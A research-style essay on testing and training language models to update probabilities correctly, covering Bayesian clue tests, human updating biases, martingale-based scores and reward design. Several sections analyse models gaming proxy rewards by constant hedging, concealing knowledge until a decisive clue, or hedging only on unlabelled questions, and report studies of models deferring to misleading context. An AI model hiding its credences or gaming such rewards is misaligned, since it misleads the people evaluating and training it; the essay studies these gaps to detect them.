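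Insufficient updating is probably not the only cause of the low slopes. Imran and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they found that the slope was lower when the evidence was less probable under the model. Their evidence was often a long phrase, and a phrase's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so incidental choices of wording can distort the ratio. Such random error in the expected updates flattens the fitted line even if the model responds correctly on average. Imran and colleagues also caution that the probability of a phrase may be a poor measure of what a model would act on.

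Pal and colleagues applied the same standard to instruction-tuned models, using a question with a known answer. They randomly split the measurements in each of 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset into two groups. The model received the first group, which might include glucose level and number of pregnancies, and judged whether the patient would count as diabetic. The probability it gave to "true" was its prior, p₁. It then received the remaining measurements in a second turn and answered again, and the new probability was its posterior, p₂.

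They also elicited the probability of the new measurements for a patient with diabetes (L₁) and for one without it (L₀). Bayes' rule turns these into the posterior that the model ought to have reported:

p₂* = L₁p₁ / [L₁p₁ + L₀(1 − p₁)]

The average squared gap between p₂ and p₂* was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. Pal and colleagues take square roots and describe these as mismatches of about 24% at best and 50% at worst, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their abstract gives the average difference as up to 30%. The 30% and 50% figures can both be true because squaring gives more weight to the largest gaps.

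We can't tell from a gap between p₂ and p₂* alone which of the two is wrong. The likelihoods might have been poor estimates, since few people could say how probable a particular body-mass index and age are for a patient with diabetes. But for every model except GPT-4o, the calculated posterior predicted the actual diagnosis better than the reported one, which suggests that the likelihoods weren't the problem. Even the prior did better than the reported posterior, so the extra measurements made the models' answers worse. The models seem to have had useful information about the new evidence but failed to use it when they updated. These models are old now, and they could see their first answer when they gave the second, which may have influenced them.

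Models can also update too much. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) tested Llama-3.1-70B on two-player poker, where an opponent's actions are evidence about their cards. The benchmark came from a computed Bayesian posterior rather than the model's own likelihoods. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. The model updated by roughly the same amount however strong the evidence was.

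A tester who used clues of only one strength could easily miss a model that updates by the same amount however strong the evidence is. A model that always moves by 3 in log odds would correctly go from 0.5 to 0.95 after the archivist's report, but it would make the same move after a supplier's stamp that favours the later date by only 2 to 1. The protocol includes partial clues partly to catch such a model.

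When a source only gives an answer, the tester can get the model's own likelihood by asking one extra question in a separate conversation, namely how often the model thinks the source is right. If the model says the archivist is right 80% of the time, a move from 0.5 to 0.80 is a full update. If it says 95%, the same move is less than half of the update its own estimate implies, measured in log-odds.

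This standard tests consistency, so a model can meet it and still be badly wrong about the evidence. If a model believes painters used titanium white just as often in the 1880s as in the 1920s, then by this standard it should not change its answer after reading the laboratory report. It would pass, and only the separate comprehension question would reveal its mistaken belief.

### The movement of informed people

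News about elections or company launches comes with no stated reliability, and a model's own likelihood estimates may be inaccurate, so a tester might compare the model's updates with those of people who follow the subject. Yuan and colleagues do this in their EvolveCast framework, which uses the combined forecast on Metaculus as a stand-in for rational updating.

Their main argument is against the alternative of scoring forecasts by what eventually happened. Suppose a credible rumour justifies raising the probability of a product launch from 55% to 70%. If the launch goes ahead, scoring by the outcome would favour a model that had blindly said 100% from the start. Scoring against the crowd's forecast at the time avoids this problem.

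The models did poorly by this standard. Yuan and colleagues classified each movement as up, down or still, and compared the model's label with the crowd's. The three reasoning models matched the crowd in 25% to 35% of cases, while random guessing would match it in a third. The size of a model's movement typically differed from the crowd's by about 15 or 16 percentage points.

Part of the difficulty was giving numbers. The largest model had originally rated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a shift of a few percentage points. When the researchers instead asked it directly which way the news should move the forecast, agreement rose from 34% to nearly 49%.

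The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the crowd's movement reflects everything forecasters learned between the date of the question and the date of the article, whereas the model in the main test received one title and headline. When Yuan and colleagues gave the models the whole sequence of articles, agreement fell for the two larger models, but that sequence still contained only the articles their search found.

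There is a more specific problem for decisive clues. Yuan and colleagues do not use the crowd's probability directly. If P is the probability that the crowd gives to the outcome that proved correct, they convert it to

h = σ((ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log odds back into a probability. When P is 0.5, h is also 0.5. But when P is 0.99, h is only 0.73, and it can't go any higher than that even when P is 1. If a crowd rightly moved from 0.5 to 0.99 after decisive news, the reference would rise by 0.23, and a model that made the same move would appear to have gone more than twice as far as it should. A crowd that wrongly moved to 0.01 would lower the reference by almost 0.5. Two equally strong clues for opposite answers would therefore have targets of very different sizes.

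A different conversion would fix that, but it would not settle whether people update correctly in the first place. Much research suggests that they don't, and that their errors depend on how strong the evidence is.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024), Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler gave 500 people a version of the urn puzzle. A green deck had more spades than diamonds, and a purple deck had more diamonds than spades. Participants saw one card from a randomly chosen deck and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. Almost everyone updated in the right direction, but on average they updated too much when the decks were nearly alike and too little when the decks were very different.

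The economists think this happens because people can usually tell which way a piece of evidence points but are unsure how strong it is. They know their estimate of its strength is rough, so they adjust it towards a middling value. This makes weak evidence seem stronger than it is and strong evidence seem weaker. In the extreme case, a person ignores their estimate and always updates by the same amount, much as Llama-3.1-70B did at poker.

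An earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021, revised 2023), fits a curve to the results of the card experiment. If S is the log likelihood ratio of a card, the average strength that people perceive is

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The table applies this curve to decks with different compositions, for someone who starts at 0.5. The last two rows depend on the assumption that the curve still holds for very strong evidence.

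| Share of the deck in its main suit | Correct answer | Answer implied by the curve | Perceived strength as a share of true strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 64% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.6 |

People switch from overreacting to underreacting at about 64%. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, probably because they hadn't used weak enough evidence. In a survey of 21 papers on this kind of task, no single card or chip had a share below 60%.

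The pattern also appeared outside card games. Basketball fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter and underreacted to one in the fourth, when a basket is much stronger evidence of who will win. Prices of options on the S&P 500 index moved too much when the outcome was months away and, if anything, too little in the last two weeks. Professional investors had money at stake in those markets, so incentives alone don't seem to remove the error.

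People underreact to very strong evidence, such as a decisive clue. If the curve holds for evidence this strong, an average person would treat the 99-to-1 laboratory report as if it were about 17 to 1. If human responses were the standard, a model that copied human caution would therefore look ideal, and one that responded perfectly would look credulous.

People also give too little importance to where evidence comes from. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarises his experiments with Dale Griffin on how people judge evidence that is striking but flimsy, or unremarkable but solid. Participants were swayed too much by the warmth of a letter of recommendation and too little by the credibility of its writer. When judging samples, they paid too much attention to the proportion and too little to the sample size, which is close to neglecting the weight of a belief.

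Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in seventeen favor 60% equally, by about 3.4 to 1, but the unbroken run looks more convincing. In the portrait test, people who make this mistake might give too much credit to an anonymous claim that the portrait is "obviously twentieth-century" and too little to a dry sale catalogue. A model that imitated them would do badly on the comparison that distinguishes using evidence from deferring to it.

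The wording of the question can reverse the direction of the error. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that participants given the same kind of information underreacted when they inferred a hidden state and overreacted when they forecast a future outcome. Metaculus questions are forecasts, while a question about when someone painted a portrait concerns something already settled. A human benchmark from one kind of question may be wrong for the other.

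Expert judgement is a safer guide where people get quick and regular feedback. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2002) describes weather forecasters as an exception to the usual overconfidence, because they soon learn whether it rained. People forecasting events years away don't get this quick feedback. For those questions, the way people revise their forecasts might still show whether a piece of news makes an event more or less likely, but a tester should use the likelihood ratio of a decisive clue to work out how far it should move a model.

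## Why coherence rules and rewards can miss a constant hedge

Working out the correct update for each question takes effort, and nobody knows the likelihood ratio for much of the news. A tester with hundreds of questions might prefer a rule that checks a model's updates as a whole, without requiring right answers or likelihood ratios. At least two such rules follow from probability theory. They catch several kinds of bad updating, but a model that always answers 0.5 satisfies both, just as it passes the negation check.

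### Two rules for updates in general

Under the martingale property, a rational reasoner's expected future credence equals their present credence. Someone whose credence is 0.5 today but who expects it to be 0.6 tomorrow already has a reason to raise it, so 0.5 isn't their best estimate.

To derive the rule for one yes-or-no question, let p be the credence in "yes", a the probability of seeing a certain clue if the answer is yes, and b the probability of seeing it if the answer is no. The clue turns up with probability pa + (1 − p)b, and Bayes' rule then moves the credence to pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]. Multiplying these two gives pa. The same steps for the case where the clue doesn't turn up give p(1 − a). The expected credence is the sum of the two:

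pa + p(1 − a) = p

For the unsigned portrait, a model that starts at 0.5 should expect a report of titanium white a quarter of the time (the average of 99 in 200 and 1 in 200). That report would raise its probability to 0.99. A report of no titanium white, expected the other three quarters of the time, would lower it to about 0.34. Weighted by how likely each report is, the two results average 0.5, which is where the model started.

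Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a second rule from this one. They measure movement by the squared change in credence, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The rule is that a rational reasoner's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds without growing more certain break it.

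The proof takes one line of algebra. If q is the credence after the clue, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. By the martingale property, q averages to p, so the right side averages to zero. In the portrait example, the squared movement is 0.24 after a report of titanium white and about 0.027 otherwise, and averages 0.08. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to an average of 0.17, also a change of 0.08.

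This identity works well for detecting people whose probabilities move too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who repeatedly gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' movement exceeded their reduction in uncertainty by 20%.

### Why a constant 0.5 passes

A model that always assigns a probability of 0.5 satisfies the martingale property because its expected change is zero. It also satisfies the identity between movement and uncertainty reduction, because its movement is 0 and its uncertainty stays at 0.25, a reduction of 0.

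The equality would also hold if the model changed its answer. When p is 0.5, the factor (2p − 1) is zero, so movement equals the reduction in uncertainty whatever the second answer is. Augenblick and Rabin note that their test will therefore never detect an error in updating from 0.5. A model that started at 0.5 and jumped to 0.99 after every clue, including placebos, would pass. This is a problem for the clue test, which mostly uses questions on which the model starts near 0.5.

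Augenblick and Rabin suggest catching more errors by adding the true answer to the end of the sequence, as a final credence of 0 or 1. This catches most constant answers. Suppose a model always says 0.7 and half the claims are true. The last step adds an average movement of 0.29, but uncertainty falls by only 0.21. For a model that always says 0.5, movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.25, so it passes the test even after the tester has revealed the answers.

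When the starting probability isn't 0.5, a model can pass by ignoring evidence altogether. Suppose one portrait in five dates from after 1900, and a model correctly starts at 0.2. An archivist who is right 80% of the time then gives her opinion. The table shows the results if the model makes only part of the correct update, measured in log odds.

| Share of the correct update | Answer if she says "after 1900" | Answer if she says "1900 or earlier" | Average movement minus average reduction in uncertainty |
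|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.41 | 0.08 | −0.007 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.011 |
| 25% | 0.26 | 0.15 | −0.009 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.18 | −0.004 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The model that uses none of the evidence looks perfect, while the one that uses half of it looks worst. Augenblick and Rabin explain that someone who treats a signal as nearly pure noise hardly changes their beliefs, so there is little change to criticize.

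Pooling clues of different strengths can also hide errors. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak clues and underreact to strong ones, and these errors pull the average in opposite directions. Augenblick and Rabin describe such a case, in which movement and uncertainty reduction nearly balanced overall despite clear overreaction early and clear underreaction later. A tester who uses the identity should calculate it separately for each strength of clue.

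Neither rule requires the reasoner to learn anything. Augenblick and Rabin don't always regard this as a fault, because a person who ignores a signal has the same credences as a rational person who never received it. They add that a rational person can miss a signal, "but maybe not glaring evidence".

The clue test supplies the glaring evidence. The tester knows that the model has received a clue that settles the question, so a model at 0.5 should show a movement of (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25. For a 99-to-1 clue, the movement should be 0.24. The constant hedger's movement is 0, which satisfies the identity but is smaller than the clue warrants.

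It matters that the clue arrives all at once, because very small movements during a long run of news are poor evidence of default hedging. Suppose a forecaster thinks a politician has an even chance of getting through the next hundred days without a career-ending gaffe. Each day without one raises the forecaster's credence slightly, until it reaches 1 after a hundred days. The squared movements add up to only about 0.003, although the forecaster did everything right.

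### Predicting updates from first answers

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the martingale property into a measurement. If updates are unpredictable, a model's first credence should not help to predict which way it will move. They fit a straight line through many questions:

change in credence = β₁ × first credence + β₀ + error

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which is ideally zero. A positive slope means that credences tend to move further in the direction they already lean, a pattern called belief entrenchment. At a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 raises its credence by 0.04 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.5.

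The study tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model received no special instructions, or was told to think critically or to stick to its first view.

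A second model, usually GPT-4o, produced the credences by reading each reasoning trace and rating how strongly it supported the claim. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 with one human rater's and 0.72 with another's, on about 20 problems each.

When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. These scores are slopes for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. Instructions to think critically barely helped, with an average of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instructions. The result was less clear when two copies of a model debated each other. In debates about forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

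He and colleagues also found that set-ups whose scores were further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores on the forecasting questions. They could not show the same link for paper reviews, and they attribute this to noisy acceptance decisions. For step-by-step forecasts, their fitted line gives a Brier score slightly better than 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero, and worse than 0.25 at 0.04. A constant hedger, which scores 0.25, would therefore get a better Brier score than a mildly entrenched model that was trying to forecast.

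The Martingale Score is undefined for a model that always says 0.5. Its slope depends on differences between first credences, and this model has none, so the formula divides zero by zero. A model that gives varied first credences and then repeats each one, whatever it reads, gets a perfect score of zero. So does a model that raises every credence by 0.1, because the intercept β₀ absorbs the predictable rise.

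He et al. studied how models' credences change as the models reason, and left the response to new external evidence for later work. Their positive scores therefore don't show how a model would respond to new evidence such as a laboratory report.

### When the evidence comes from outside

If a tester shows opposed clues equally often, the best possible model gets one of the worst possible Martingale Scores. Suppose each clue settles the question completely. A perfect updater with starting credence p ends at 1 after one clue and 0 after the other, so its average final credence is 0.5 whatever p is. Its average change is 0.5 − p, which has a slope of −1 against p. A model that ignores both clues never changes its credence, so it gets the ideal score of zero.

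With 99-to-1 clues, the effect is almost as strong. A model that starts at 0.2 should move to about 0.96 after the clue for the later date and to 0.003 after the clue for the earlier one. These average 0.48, a rise of 0.28. The average for a model that starts at 0.8 should fall by the same amount, so the slope is about −0.94.

The martingale property isn't at fault here. It concerns clues that turn up as often as the reasoner expects, and a model at 0.2 expects the clue for the later date only about 21% of the time. The tester showed it half the time. The repair is to weight each answer by how often the model should have expected that clue:

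0.206 × 0.961 + 0.794 × 0.003 = 0.20

This recovers the first answer, as it should. The weighted average usefully checks whether two updates are consistent with each other, but a model that repeats 0.2 both times also passes.

Real evidence raises a subtler version of the same problem. If a model's first answers are overconfident, the evidence will contradict them more often than its credences imply. Even if the model updates perfectly, its credences will tend to fall back towards the middle, making the slope negative. A negative slope after real evidence may therefore indicate either overreaction to the evidence or overconfidence before it arrived.

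That ambiguity bears on the most detailed use of these measures so far, *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In that study, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed experiments in fields such as protein engineering and catalysis. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a batch of candidates and then saw the measured results. A separate model read that model's reasoning and estimated how likely each option, such as a particular solvent, was to belong to the best candidate.

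The slopes were negative and movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty in every round, whether or not the prompt revealed the chemistry. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overreact to new data instead of sticking to their initial views. Credences moved roughly three times as far in the first update as in later ones. The two studies found slopes of opposite sign, but the results needn't conflict, because He and colleagues mostly observed models reasoning, while Akke and colleagues kept giving them new results. However, we would also see a large first update if the models had started out too confident in their chemical knowledge.

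Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the measurement itself. If a judge misreads a first credence as too high, the change from it looks too low, so random error alone produces a negative slope. For a rational reasoner, the expected slope is

−σ² / (V + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the error and V is the variance of the true credences. Random error also adds 2σ² to the movement at every step, as Augenblick and Rabin had already worked out. In a simulation with realistic error, a perfectly rational agent got a slope of −0.035. That is almost as large as the average He and colleagues reported for forecasts, with the opposite sign. Error of this kind can't explain their positive scores, and may even have lowered them.

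If a default hedger's answers wobble slightly, say between 0.48 and 0.52, its true credence still never varies, so V is zero and the formula gives a slope of −1. A perfect updater that saw both opposed clues equally often has the same slope. In both cases the second answer doesn't depend on the first, because the hedger ignores the clue and the updater relies on it entirely.

To remove the bias, Akke and colleagues predict the change from the previous round's credence, because its error is independent of the errors in the change. Their corrected slope for the simulated agent was 0.002. A clue test has only one round before the clue, but the tester can remove the same bias by asking the first question twice in separate conversations, using one answer to calculate the change and the other to predict it. For the wobbling hedger, the corrected formula again has a denominator of zero, so the slope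 is undefined, which is more informative than a seemingly precise −1.

### Using the rules as rewards

A gap in a test does more damage when the test becomes a training target, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the premise behind training on a proxy reward, which is that raising a good proxy should also raise the reward people care about. A constant hedge breaks that premise for both rules because it earns the full score without any honest uncertainty. It also breaks the premise when the reward is agreement with the majority of a model's own samples, one of several rewards *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists that don't require known correct answers.

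He and colleagues suggest training on the Martingale Score. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on a closely related objective. Each model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The average probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although the models had received no new information about the question. The training taught the models to make their early predictions match their later ones.

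Drift fell sharply and accuracy held up, but the effect on calibration was mixed. When the trained Llama model saw one sampled answer before responding, its average gap between confidence and accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 0.12, half that of the original model asked directly. On science questions, the gap rose from 0.13 to 0.19. When it saw five sampled answers, the trained model did better than the original on all three question sets. Kim, Lee and colleagues conclude that enforcing the martingale property doesn't steadily improve calibration, and acknowledge that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct. A model that gave every option the same probability each time would have no drift, so this training would not push it to change.

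Adding the clue test to the reward makes a constant hedge detectable. The tester can penalise the squared distance between the model's answer after the clue and the answer Bayes' rule requires, given the model's first answer. But a model with concealed knowledge avoids this penalty if it hedges only until a clue reveals the answer.

The table compares three models whose information supports the right answer with probability 0.95. The clue favours that answer by 99 to 1. The last column gives the average Brier penalty on the first answer, over many questions where the models' information is equally good.

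| Model | First answer | After the clue | Coherence penalty | Clue-test penalty | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Constant hedger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Hedges until told | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The clue test separates the constant hedger from the others, but gives the honest model and the one that hedges until told the same full marks. Only the Brier penalty distinguishes those two, and it requires labelled questions, meaning ones with known answers. (Detecting concealed knowledge without labels is a separate problem.)

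A badly designed clue reward, such as one equal to the squared change in the model's credence after a true clue, would make matters worse. If the clue settles the question, the second credence is 1 or 0, so the squared change equals the Brier score of the first answer. The reward is therefore larger when the first answer is worse. For a claim the model knows to be true, a first answer of 0.5 earns 0.25, while 0.05 earns 0.90. If the developer also applied an equally weighted Brier penalty to the first answer, the reward and penalty would cancel out completely.

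The clue reward should also cover partial clues, placebos and unreliable assertions, each with its own correct update. If every clue in training is decisive, a model can get the maximum reward by adopting whatever the prompt asserts.

### What labels and new clue types can repair

The Brier penalty works because honest reporting minimises it. If a model's private credence is c and it reports r, its expected penalty, by its own lights, is

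(r − c)² + c(1 − c)

If a model's private credence is c, hedging at 0.5 adds (0.5 − c)² to its penalty. That is about 0.20 when c is 0.95, but only 0.04 when c is 0.7 and 0.01 when c is 0.6. The penalty therefore discourages hiding firm knowledge far more than hiding a slight leaning.

A reward for calibration alone can miss a constant hedge. If half the claims in a set are true, a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score penalizes this hedge because it also rewards answers that separate true claims from false ones.

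The number of labels needed to discourage hedging depends on what else the training rewards. Suppose human raters like cautious answers, which adds 0.01 to the model's reward for each question it hedges on. If the model can't tell which questions have labels, labelling just over 5% of them is enough to make hedging reduce its expected reward when its private credence is 0.95. At 0.7, the share has to exceed 25%. At 0.6, even if every question is labelled, hedging earns the same expected reward as reporting the credence. The 0.01 bonus is made up, but with any reward for caution, discouraging hedging takes more labels when the model leans weakly towards an answer than when it leans strongly.

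A harder problem is that a model may be able to distinguish labelled questions from unlabelled ones. Labelled questions tend to be about settled facts, while the questions for which people want the clue test have no known answers. A model could learn to answer the first kind honestly and hedge on the second without being penalised, since the Brier penalty applies only to labelled questions. Developers can make the two kinds harder to distinguish by including questions that were open until recently, such as forecasts that have resolved since the model's training data ended, but they can't remove the difference for questions that nobody will settle for decades.

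Held-out clue types address a different weakness, which is that a model may learn to recognise a format instead of weighing evidence. A developer might train on laboratory reports and multiplication certificates, then test on sale catalogues and election news. A model that had learned only the formats would respond well only to the types it trained on. But a model that hedges until it is told the answer would pass, because that policy works with any clue the model understands and believes. The test measures how the model responds to new types of clue, so it misses the knowledge the model withholds in its first answer, before it sees any clue.

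There is encouraging evidence that training on exact probabilities can change how a model acts on evidence. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses nearly the opposite fault, in which models answer before they have enough evidence. In one task, a model lifts cups to find a hidden object and must decide when to name a cup. The simulator contains the rules, so it can calculate at every step which answers are still possible given the evidence.

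Their reward depends on that calculation, not on where the object is. When two cups remain possible, lifting one scores about −0.07, while naming one scores about −7.5 even if the guess is right. An ordinary reward for correct answers would favor the lucky guess, and when they trained models that way, average accuracy fell below that of the untrained models. A Brier penalty has a milder version of the same problem. On any single question, a lucky 0.99 scores better than a 0.5 that reflects real uncertainty, although reporting the real uncertainty scores better on average.

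Sin and colleagues trained three models and tested them on three benchmarks, two of which the models had not seen in training. Results improved for all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1% on average. Before each action, the models also listed the answers they still thought possible. Before training, they listed several answers but committed to one anyway on 3% to 68% of the turns where the evidence was still insufficient. Training reduced this to between 0.1% and 2.2%.

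This reward discourages constant hedging because it favours answering once the evidence is sufficient, as well as waiting until then. The improvement also carried over to unseen benchmarks, the kind of generalisation a held-out clue type would test. But the models' lists did not become consistently more accurate. Training mostly made the models act in line with their stated beliefs, and they remained about as likely to misread the evidence.

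The method also depends on the simulator placing the object at random, so that everything the model can know about its location comes from the cups it has lifted. The model has no earlier knowledge to conceal, so a reward based on the visible evidence gives exactly the right target. On an open question, such as one about a real portrait, the model may have learned something in training that the tester can't see. The same calculation would still set the target for the first answer at 0.5, and would penalise a model that honestly reported 0.95.

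## When a large update does not show ignorance

A large update after a decisive clue rules out default hedging, but it doesn't show that the model was ignorant, because models that defer to the tester or conceal what they know also update sharply. A tester can usually detect deference with weak evidence and can sometimes detect concealed knowledge with opposing clues.

### Models that abandon answers they knew

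Deference shows most clearly on questions that a model can already answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis. A tester who took a changed answer as a sign of ignorance would conclude that the model hadn't known most of these answers.

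We can use older results to estimate how weakly a changed answer indicates ignorance. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. Each model answered once from memory and again with a document in which the researchers had often changed the answer. GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time when it had been right and the document was wrong, and 90% of the time when it had been wrong and the document was right.

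GPT-4o was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to switch when it hadn't known the answer as when it had. A tester who gives even odds that it knew the answer should raise the probability of ignorance only to 0.60 after seeing it switch. For Claude Opus, which adopted the answers in wrong documents 31% of the time, the figure is 0.74, though both models are long outdated. Some of the altered answers were also absurd, such as a drug dose ten times too high, and models rejected those more often, so a switch to a plausible false answer would probably be even weaker evidence of ignorance.

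Some of this apparent deference comes from following instructions. The standard prompt in *ClashEval* told models to use the retrieved text to answer the question. When Wu and colleagues instead told GPT-4 to consider the text but use reasonable judgement, it followed the text less often. The prompt in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* was stricter, telling models to answer only from the supplied sources. When a false passage turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model may have taken the passage as evidence or only followed the instruction. A tester should therefore present a clue without telling the model to rely on it.

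A drop in the model's uncertainty doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge beforehand, either. In the same experiments, uncertainty fell when a correct passage fixed a wrong answer, much as it did after the false passages.

### How far prior knowledge protects an answer

Researchers once disagreed about whether models favour what they learned in training or what they read in the prompt. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2021 study found a strong preference for training data, while a 2023 study found that models could favour either source, depending on how the context was framed. In their own results, for every additional 10 percentage points of probability a model gave its first answer, it was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer, depending on the subject.

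That is fairly weak protection, and GPT-4o could have done better by using its own probabilities to choose between its first and second answers. Wu and colleagues ranked the probability of each first answer among all its first answers, and the probability of each second answer among all its second answers. Keeping whichever answer ranked higher for each question raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

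Confidence in a single answer may also be the wrong thing to measure. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model holds a fact more firmly when it also knows related facts. For each question, they wrote about eight neighbouring questions and calculated

score = share of right answers to the question × geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours

If a model always gets the main question right and gets three neighbours right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, its score is about 0.74. Xu and colleagues took questions that a model always answered correctly and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. Under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% in the high group and 28.8% in the low group. The reasoning version's accuracy fell less, by 11.3% and 22.6%. The reasoning version also declined to answer more often on the low-scoring questions, so a misleading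 clue can produce a new hedge as well as a wrong answer.

The groups do differ, but models abandoned even well-connected knowledge fairly often, so deference could still explain many large updates. Neighbouring questions may be more useful before the clue than after it. If a model hedges on the date of the portrait, the tester can ask who the sitter was, when the painter was active and how the museum acquired the work. The tester needs to know those answers, but not the date itself. A model that answers all of these questions correctly probably had some basis for estimating the date.

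### Telling deference from good updating

Deference looks like good updating when the evidence is strong, so a tester has to look at what a model does with weak evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran what amounts to a clue test with all the necessary controls. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it that another language model had answered the same question, and gave that adviser's accuracy as a figure from 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed with Gemma, disagreed, or had its answer blanked out, which makes a good placebo. (There was no adviser, so the researchers could choose its answers freely.)

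A source that is right with probability r has a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r), so an adviser who is right half the time provides no evidence, and a model should switch only if its confidence in its first choice is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched far too readily. The table gives the confidence at which it switched half the time when it could not see its first answer. The last column assumes that a model switching half the time is at even odds.

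| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Switch only if confidence is below | Gemma switched half the time at | Correct strength of the advice | Strength implied by Gemma's switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.5 to 1 | 11.5 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 2.3 to 1 | 24 to 1 |

An adviser no better than a coin toss could therefore overturn most answers that Gemma held with less than 77% confidence. But Gemma didn't simply defer to the adviser, since it switched more often as the adviser's stated accuracy rose and less often as its own confidence rose. When the adviser's answer was blank, Gemma's confidence stayed, on average, almost exactly where it should have been.

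Advice against Gemma's choice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required, while advice in favour raised it only 1.095 times as much as the rule required. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone would make a model overreact to both, so they describe Gemma as oversensitive to contradiction. They found similar overreaction to opposing advice in GPT-4o. Both models are old, but the experimental design would work on any model that gives probabilities.

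An experiment on health claims separates the source from the quality of the evidence. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, had four models rate 12 claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each model then wrote a statement contradicting its own rating. The researchers attributed that statement to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and backed it with one of four studies, from a pilot with 24 people to a replicated trial with 8,200. They numbered both scales from 1 to 4 and defined

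Trust Elasticity = points moved towards the new statement / (source level × evidence level)

This measure is highest for models that move on poor evidence. A two-point move scores 2 after the Reddit user's pilot study but 0.125 after the World Health Organization's trial. A model that moved two points in all 16 combinations would average 0.54, which is also what Grok-3 averaged on the claim that a ketogenic diet makes calorie counting largely obsolete. With the two weaker kinds of study, Grok-3 never moved further for a professor or the World Health Organization than for a Reddit user or a dietitian. This is close to what we would expect from a model that moves by a fixed amount regardless of the evidence.

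On clearly false claims, such as that childhood vaccines cause autism, the averages ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama 3.3 70B. A model that always moved one point would average 0.27, so Llama showed less resistance than Qi and Lerman suggest when they describe all of these averages as near zero. On reasonable claims stated in absolute terms, such as that walking more than 7,500 steps a day brings no further benefit, Llama averaged about 0.73. Some of that movement may be sensible, because such claims deserve some softening.

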